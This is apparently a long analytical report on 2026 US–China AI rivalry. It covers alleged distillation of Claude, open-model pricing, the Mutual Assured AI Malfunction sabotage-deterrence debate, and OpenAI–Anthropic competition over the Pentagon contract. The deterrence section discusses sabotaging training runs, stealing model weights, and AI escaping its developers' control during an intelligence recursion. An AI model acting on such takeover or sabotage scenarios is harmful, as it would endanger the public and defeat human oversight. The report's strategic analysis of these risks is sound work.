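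### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to a House committee on 12 February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers later that month and seven in September, in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). In the table, an exchange is one request to Claude and its reply.

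| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May–July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

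The February campaigns allegedly used about 24,000 accounts in total. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers in June that Alibaba had used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two exchange totals would count some exchanges twice.

The exchange totals include ordinary customer traffic as well as answers copied for training. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, passed off its replies as their models' work, and saved some of these exchanges for training.

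The US government made similar accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covers a White House memo of 23 April by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named StepFun and the five companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies claimed that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. They also claimed that the Chinese government was probably aware of it, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

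China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

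*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later. Many people accuse American developers of training on other people's work without permission, which opens the developers to a charge of hypocrisy but doesn't make their own accusations false.

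### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says the request details in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and the United States and China have no agreed way of gathering or confirming such evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and its *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues for preserving the American lead.

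The best independent evidence comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that distilling American models had spread from universities into industry. In a 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. The documents make the general accusation credible, but they don't confirm Anthropic's totals or its claims of fraud.

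Outsiders can only guess how much the copying helped. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per exchange, which puts the February campaigns at 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training dataset for Olmo 3, an American open model he worked on, had 20 billion. He judged that the copying could meaningfully improve a model but that DeepSeek's share was negligible. Anthropic's later figure for DeepSeek is about 80 times as high, so his judgement about DeepSeek may be out of date.

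CNAS says that properly testing how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues that distillation must be worthwhile, because otherwise these companies would be making a remarkable mistake. But their use of it shows only that they expect the benefit to exceed the cost, and that benefit could be small because buying answers is cheap compared with buying chips.

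ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most specific estimate, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation lets the Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. The remaining gap is close to the average lag of seven months reported by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

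The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything else that helps Chinese developers would also shrink the gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how ideas spread through gossip, researchers changing jobs and public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

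Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If distillation matters as much as the US government believes, the gap should now widen. But the November rule on renting chips took effect at almost the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 could be due to either the rule or the defences.

### American rivals share information

OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, but both lose if a third company copies their models. In February, Anthropic said it was sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. Chen and Zhang cite a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on the problem. The White House also said it would share information with American companies.

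A single developer often can't see a whole copying campaign. According to Anthropic, Zhipu collected answers about cybersecurity from another American company's best model and had Claude grade them. Each company would have seen only its own part.

CNAS reports that legal and privacy rules limit how far developers can share live data. Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude, promises customers it won't pass their requests or the answers to the developer. The big cloud companies also earn money by hosting models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so they have less reason than Anthropic to worry about who is ahead.

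The defences can also inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic warns that some software built on Claude may need changes, particularly software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation.

### How a free model limits prices

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Competition among these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. A company with a better, closed model can then charge extra only for the difference in quality.

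Suppose an open model costs $10 for 1,000 tasks and gets 810 right, while a closed model gets 900 right. The table shows the most a customer would pay for the closed model, depending on what one correct result is worth. The last column shows this maximum if the alternative is instead a closed rival that gets 890 right for $60.

| Value of one correct result | No competitor | Open model | Closed rival |
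|---|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | $180 | $28 | $62 |
| $1 | $900 | $100 | $70 |
| $5 | $4,500 | $460 | $110 |

When a correct result is worth $1, for example, the closed model's 90 extra successes are worth $90, so the customer will pay up to $100. The open model sets the lower limit only for the least valuable work, and it sets no limit for tasks it can't do at all. The closed rival sets the limit for the rest. If OpenAI and Anthropic are close in quality, they may therefore hold down each other's prices for difficult work more than any Chinese model does.

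The limit also takes effect late, because open models take time to catch up. In April 2026, MIT researcher Shayne Longpre, citing Epoch AI, put the gap at about three to six months, according to Fast Company Middle East. By late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. These figures don't form a clear trend, since some cover all open models and others only Chinese ones. They may also understate the American lead, because Epoch dates models by public release, and American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

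A shorter lead over open models gives a developer less time to recover the cost of a model. If a training run cost $1 billion and the developer could charge a premium only until open models caught up, it would need to earn about $330 million a month above its running costs with a three-month lead, or about $140 million with a seven-month lead. Either amount looks manageable for Anthropic, whose sales averaged over $5 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, although a single run is only part of a developer's research spending.

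Sales at OpenAI and Anthropic rose quickly in 2026 despite the cheap Chinese models, which is good evidence that free models are not driving them out of business. The models could still be harming them, because revenue can rise while prices fall if customers use AI much more.

### Undercutting America or looking for users?

Some American officials see a deliberate effort to weaken US companies. In its June letter, Anthropic warned that distillation would turn hundreds of billions of dollars of US investment into a "massive subsidy" for America's competitors. Publishing the weights would spread the benefit, since other Chinese companies can learn from the published model. A company gains little by helping its domestic competitors, so publishing fits a national strategy better than ordinary self-interest.

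But Reuters found no Chinese government documents telling companies to distil American models. Chinese policies encourage distillation in general, as a way to get small, cheap AI systems into factories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a writer who visited most of China's leading AI developers, argues against attributing some companies' conduct to the whole country.

A company short of chips has its own reasons to publish a model. It can't serve many customers itself, but the company can still win users and a reputation if other people run the model on their own chips. Publishing also helps Chinese chipmakers, because programmers can adapt an open model to run on Chinese hardware.

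Chinese companies were cutting prices long before the accusations of 2026. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a very cheap model, Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97% and Baidu made two models free. The cuts were for the Chinese market, where OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell, so the companies were mainly competing with each other. American companies publish models too. Meta gave away its Llama models for years, and OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025.

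The commercial explanation is therefore more convincing, because it accounts for the low prices and the open releases without assuming a plan that nobody has documented. The Chinese government may still welcome the pressure on American companies.

### Who gains and who loses

Neither practice is clearly aimed at weakening a rival. Chinese developers would benefit from copying Claude even if it did Anthropic no harm. They also need American developers to keep improving their models, because otherwise they would have nothing new to learn by copying them. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. It argues that if American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese developers would lose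 roughly six months of new models to learn from.

American developers are probably worse off than they would have been. They have lost some of their lead and pricing power and have to pay for defences, though nobody has a reliable figure for the total.

Chinese developers seem to have gained more than they lost, so this isn't mutual weakening, but they did take some risks. If Anthropic's account is right, the requests that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included work on a case-management system for a Chinese police department, and Moonshot's included surveillance footage from a user probably connected to the Chinese military. Both developers would have given an American company information that Beijing would want to protect. American retaliation has so far been mild. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting in July 2026, but the US had added no Chinese company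 to the Entity List by November.

Resellers and the companies that host open models act as go-betweens, but they do it to make money, as the data centres in Malaysia do. There is also little sign that Chinese developers chose copying because they feared the consequences of an open attack. They were short of computing power and could buy answers from American companies' models.

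## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Sabotage would slow or stop a rival's AI project, whereas copying the rival's model leaves the project running. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to threaten sabotage as AI becomes more powerful, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. In their account, a country that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to disrupt its project before it succeeds, perhaps by secretly interfering with a training run or damaging data centres. They argue that this expectation should deter countries from trying.

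The argument starts from the fear that a country that alone possessed superintelligence might invent weapons nobody else could resist, or lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, think the most likely route to dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming, so rivals would have a strong reason to intervene early.

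Fear alone wouldn't keep the peace. Four premises also have to hold:

1. Countries can see a rival's dangerous project in time.
2. They are able to disrupt it.
3. The rival's retaliation would stay limited.
4. Both sides know all this in advance.

### Threatening a project instead of a country

Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces that would destroy a country after it attacks. MAIM is a threat to sabotage an AI project before it succeeds, and the country that owns the project would survive. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

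The penalty under MAIM is therefore much smaller. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in March 2025 that a country loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives it little reason to halt. Suppose success is worth 100 and sabotage works 80% of the time. A country that halts gets nothing, while one that races gets 20 on average. The threat deters it only if sabotage also destroys something else worth more than 25. Data centres might be worth that much, because a country that halted could still use them for other work, but a spoiled training run probably wouldn't be.

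Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a country determined to race, because the country would have to divert money from research to protection and might choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but in making it they give up part of the claim that the threat would prevent the race.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that nuclear deterrence depends on knowing who attacked, which can be hard to establish with AI. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to this objection, which is that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But they also want mild sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a developer that can't tell an attack from an ordinary software fault won't get the warning.

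### Recognising a bid for dominance

Satellites and spies can find large data centres, but it is much harder to know what a developer does inside them. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter just as much. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. A government could also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, for instance, the United States might think China was close to superintelligence.

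Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms if real bids for dominance are rare. For example, one in ten large AI projects might be a real bid, and analysts might recognise 90% of real bids but mistake 20% of ordinary projects for bids. Out of 100 projects, they would then flag 9 real bids and 18 ordinary projects, so two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each false alarm more harmful. They also propose that rivals let each other verify what their data centres are doing, partly through AI-assisted inspections. According to AI Frontiers, the tools for this are unlikely to be ready in time.

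Governments would also have to decide what justifies an attack. In nuclear deterrence the trigger is a missile launch, which is hard to mistake for anything else. AI capabilities improve gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney argue that a country could advance in steps too small to provoke a response.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the start of an intelligence recursion as one red line, and say that vague lines can also deter. They note that no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never specified exactly how it would respond. But everybody would notice a failed power grid, whereas an outsider might not notice when AI systems went from doing most of a company's research to doing all of it.

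### Could sabotage stop the work?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI projects are easy targets. The projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Many developers have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies. Protecting all of this would take so much time and money that a developer might fall behind.

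Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats a central objection from the RAND critique, that the United States and China each have hundreds of AI-related sites and neither could hit all the sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is strong against a plan to destroy a whole industry, but weaker against an attempt to delay one project, which might depend on only a few of those sites.

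Sabotage may only delay a rival's project. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country can rebuild data centres and move training elsewhere. Developers may also learn to spread a training run over many smaller sites, which would be harder to find and disrupt. A commenter on their essay who defends MAIM suggests that countries could agree to keep their computing power concentrated, so that each can still stop the other. That would require them to trust each other's reports about how many chips they have and where.

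A finished model's parameters (its weights) are a file, so destroying the data centre that produced them also achieves little if the owner has stored a copy elsewhere. A rival could steal the file instead of sabotaging the project. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and doing so would let it keep up. The commenter says such theft is arguably a form of MAIM, because it shrinks the leader's advantage. But theft doesn't stop the leader's project, and it spreads the dangerous technology to a second country, which makes things worse if the worry is that people will lose control of the AI.

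### The pressure to strike early

A government might attack even if it thought an alarm was probably false. In the example above, a flagged project has a one-in-three chance of being a real bid for dominance. Suppose a real bid will succeed unless somebody stops it, and the rival country will lose 100 if it succeeds. If the rival attacks, it loses 20, mainly through retaliation. It can attack now, or wait until it knows whether the project is a real bid and attack only if it is. The table shows the average gain from each choice, compared with never attacking.

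| Chance an attack works now | Chance it works later | Attack now | Wait and see | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 23 | wait |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 7 | attack now |
| 40% | 40% | −7 | 7 | wait |
| 10% | 10% | −17 | 0 | never attack |

If an attack will work just as well later, the rival gains by waiting for better evidence. If the rival expects the project to become much harder to stop, it should attack at once, even though the alarm is twice as likely to be false as true. The most dangerous time is therefore just before a project becomes harder to stop, perhaps because its owner is hardening its data centres, dispersing the work or getting close to finishing.

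How long a rival can safely wait before acting depends partly on how fast a recursion happens. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that it could take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act before the recursion began, on much weaker evidence.

The threat of sabotage might speed up the race by giving the leader its own reason to hurry. According to Mazarr, a country that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could block any later attack. AI Frontiers describes a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and tries to strike first. The RAND critique calls the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

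### What the other side would do afterwards

The hardest premise to defend concerns retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings as evidence that a vague threat can deter, but the example also counts against their argument. If fear of nuclear retaliation has protected the American power grid, it should help protect American data centres too, by deterring the would-be saboteur rather than the country developing AI.

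Karl Mueller discusses smaller attacks in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A missile strike would be obvious and could start a war, while a subtle cyberattack might go unnoticed or leave its victim unsure whom to blame. Threats of retaliation are less likely to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. But attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. The sabotage that is safest for a government is therefore the least likely to stop a superintelligence project, which puts the premise that these projects are vulnerable in tension with the premise that retaliation would be limited.

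Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to start with mild measures and escalate gradually, which would give both sides chances to negotiate. This is sensible if the rival's project takes years, but an attacker that thinks it has only weeks to stop the project may skip the mild measures.

### Do governments fear this enough?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University writing in the same volume, doubts that even very advanced AI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile missiles and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could also add decoys or disconnect its nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the AI race can still deter an invasion, so it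 has much less reason to risk a war to avoid losing.

Leaders might not agree with Mueller, though, and he thinks stability depends more on what they believe about AI than on what it can do. He cites Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 as an example of what desperate governments may do.

The evidence suggests that neither government is that desperate yet. Mazarr reports that American officials and AI executives assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. MAIM's proponents acknowledged this in a TIME opinion piece, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, where they expected MAIM to become the default "as nations wake up to this possibility".

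Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies already have strong reasons to spy on foreign AI projects and prepare ways to disrupt them. That seems likely, but secret preparations don't deter a rival, who has to know about the threat and believe it. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, so ideas about acceptable behaviour could change quickly.

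Mueller suggests that China may prefer to let the United States reach advanced AI first, learn what it can through espionage, and try to put the technology to better use. The distillation campaigns that American companies allege would fit this strategy. A country that relies on copying American models has a reason not to sabotage the projects that produce them.

### Making projects harder to attack

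Mazarr would replace MAIM with a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the promise, the United States would also protect and disperse its AI infrastructure, improve its intelligence about foreign projects and keep up in AI development. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no country would gain complete control at any single moment.

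*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive disruption and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Resilience is expensive, and Mueller warns that an attacker can look for whatever a defender has left unprotected. Building resilience could also look hostile. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate has confirmed its "belligerent intentions". If China's leaders held that view and the United States followed Mazarr's advice, China's leaders could mistake a defensive measure for the start of a bid for dominance. The table above shows the same danger. Once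 a project is well protected, it is safe from attack, but protecting it can provoke an attack unless the rival gets credible reassurance first.

### Would going faster be safer?

In a volume with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could make relations between the great powers more stable. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can't tell how capable their rivals are. She blames similar uncertainty for the crises of the early nuclear age. AGI could also make misunderstandings less likely by helping leaders foresee how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

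Kreps assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that this transparency may itself be a prisoner's dilemma, since a country that hides its progress could gain an advantage over one that doesn't. Most of the stability in her argument comes from transparency, but there would be little transparency in a fast, secret race.

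Moving faster might also make each year more dangerous. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. If speeding up shortens the period to 5 years but raises the annual risk to 4%, the total is about the same. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and will make international crises more likely. A government that believed in MAIM might treat a rival's sudden acceleration as a reason to attack.

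### Sabotage on the public record

Governments have sabotaged each other's weapons programmes. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, malicious software that had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Mueller notes that nearly all the methods that could be used against AI projects are familiar from efforts to stop countries getting nuclear weapons.

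The debate over MAIM rests mostly on such comparisons. Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney, and Mazarr don't cite any case of a government sabotaging a rival's AI project. They all wrote before most of the events of 2026, so their work can't settle what happened that year. The American accusations in 2026 about copied models and smuggled chips concern obtaining technology, not disabling it.

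The public record is a poor guide to covert action. An attacker has reason to keep quiet, and a victim may not want to reveal a weakness or may not realise that somebody caused its training run to fail.

American export controls openly exploit one of the weaknesses that Hendrycks and Khoja list, the supply of advanced chips. But the controls apply whether or not China is close to superintelligence, so they give China no reason to hold back and don't deter it in the way MAIM is supposed to.

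### Would sabotage weaken both countries?

Sabotage under MAIM would easily pass the test of aim, because its purpose is to disrupt a rival's project. It is less certain to leave the rival worse off. A delay normally hurts the rival, but it could save the rival if the AI would otherwise have escaped its developers' control.

The effect on both countries depends mostly on whether the threat works. If it persuades both to slow down without an attack, both could be better off, as they are under mutual restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. If the threat fails, they could end up sabotaging each other repeatedly, as in Root's model, or fighting a war whose damage to both far outweighs the value of an AI lead. That would weaken both countries far more than chip controls or distillation do.

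MAIM differs most from the Cold War in the role of third parties. Attacking another country's data centres is direct confrontation, even if the attacker hides its identity. An attack might hit a third country such as Malaysia, where some Chinese companies rent computing power, but that country would be a victim, not a proxy. The closest Cold War parallel is probably the air war over Korea, which both superpowers kept secret.

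## OpenAI and Anthropic: releases, prices and the Pentagon contract

No public evidence suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic has sabotaged the other's data centres or training runs. They mostly compete for customers and investors, as other technology companies do, though each has also tried to hurt the other. The most serious attack on either company in 2026 came from a customer, the US government. After Anthropic refused two terms that the military wanted in a contract, the government tried to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the military the same day.

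### Action and reaction

Reuters reported in June 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. Then, in mid-November 2022, they heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out on 30 November. The rumours may therefore have brought the launch forward by about four months. Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude early in 2022 but held it back for safety research, then released it a few months after ChatGPT.

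Each company later followed the other's lead. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, because OpenAI was having success with them. A year later, Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its programming tool. OpenAI then put more resources into its own tool, Codex, and into selling to businesses. Both companies were trying to improve their products, which hurts a rival only through ordinary competition.

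Release dates are weaker evidence that one company is reacting to the other. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Training takes months, so neither company could have built its model in response to the other's launch, though either could have moved its announcement. In September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 less than three weeks after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026) describes this as an attempt to keep pace, but most of the work on Opus 5.5 must have been done before that rollout began.

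Other companies also put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI soon afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic watched each other closely as they prepared to go public. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic announced a confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. According to Reuters, both saw listing first as a chance to shape how investors value AI companies. Executives at each company pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, and some banks put up internal barriers between the teams working for the two companies. Three people said Altman told his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, to meet a tight timetable or hire different bankers and lawyers who could.

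Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, believes his company will be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Sources told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to raise money from investors before Anthropic's listing. This doesn't seem to have made Anthropic's shares harder to sell, though it could have if investors couldn't afford both. Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target range.

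### Advertisements and accounting

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded in February with Super Bowl advertisements that showed chatbots interrupting personal advice with sales pitches and promised that Claude would stay free of advertising. The advertisements didn't name OpenAI but were plainly aimed at it, and Altman called them "deceptive", saying they misrepresented OpenAI's plans. There is no good evidence of how many customers OpenAI lost as a result.

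OpenAI aimed its complaint about Anthropic's accounting at investors. Anthropic includes its cloud partners' share of sales in its revenue, while OpenAI excludes its partner's share. If a customer pays $100 and the partner keeps $25, Anthropic's method gives revenue of $100 and OpenAI's gives $75, but the profit is the same.

OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's accounting method overstated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made a similar claim in an April memo to staff, partly to reassure employees demoralised by Anthropic's growth. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting practice, because it is the seller and its cloud partners only distribute the product.

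The difference is real, but it probably doesn't account for all of Anthropic's lead, which was nearly $11 billion over the first nine months of 2026, or about a third of its total sales. To erase that lead, the partners would have to keep a third of all Anthropic's sales, including its direct sales. The complaint didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares, though some may have paid less because of it.

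### Prices and access

OpenAI cut the prices of its cheaper models in 2026 and told investors that more cuts were possible, according to The Paypers. It said the cuts had increased usage. Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a third of its predecessor's price.

A price cut can raise revenue without raising profit. If a company charges $10 for a task that costs $6 to run, it makes $4. At $8 it makes $2, so it has to sell twice as many tasks to make the same profit. Its revenue would then be 60% higher, but it would also need twice as many chips. In practice, running costs also fall as chips and software improve, so a lower price isn't necessarily an attempt to hurt a rival.

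Withdrawing access to a model is easier to recognise as a move against a rival. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a maker of programming software, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with a few days' notice. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, although he also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity. OpenAI's purchase fell through for other reasons, and Anthropic restored access after Cognition bought Windsurf.

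In August 2025, Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service. OpenAI could use its own models instead, so it probably lost little. Windsurf suffered more because many of its customers used it specifically for Claude.

### The terms Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Most of what is known about the later dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's summary of undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

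That autumn, the department wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law doesn't address.

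The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't directly see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. The two sides were therefore arguing more about whether a supplier could set conditions on lawful military work than about what the military could do with the software.

On 24 February 2026, Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions on use. The threats were hard to reconcile, because he would be calling Anthropic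 a danger to national security while treating it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The label is meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage and infiltration. The government had never publicly applied it to an American company, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

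### OpenAI's contract

That evening, Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the department's classified network. He said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI had accepted the department's "all lawful" wording, which Anthropic had refused. OpenAI relied on existing law, technical safeguards and its own staff's involvement to keep the military within those limits.

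The announcement angered many users and some OpenAI employees. Within days, OpenAI and the department added stronger language on surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's American store that weekend, ahead of ChatGPT.

OpenAI also defended Anthropic, saying publicly that the government shouldn't label it a supply chain risk, and Altman asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court records in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But in March, Amodei accused Altman of using the dispute to help OpenAI.

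### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had issued the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The company argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no chance to respond. The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused contract terms, and that uncertainty about those terms could leave military systems disabled during an operation.

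| | San Francisco | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on military information systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, which could extend to civilian agencies after a review |
| First decision | 26 March: judge blocked the label | 8 April: court left the label in force |
| Main decision | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Later steps | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October |

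In San Francisco, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. The department's entire justification was a four-page memo written after two of its three actions. It first claimed that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The department also kept negotiating with Anthropic after applying the label, telling the company that "we are very close here". Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

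The appeals court in Washington read the other law broadly. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks that the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

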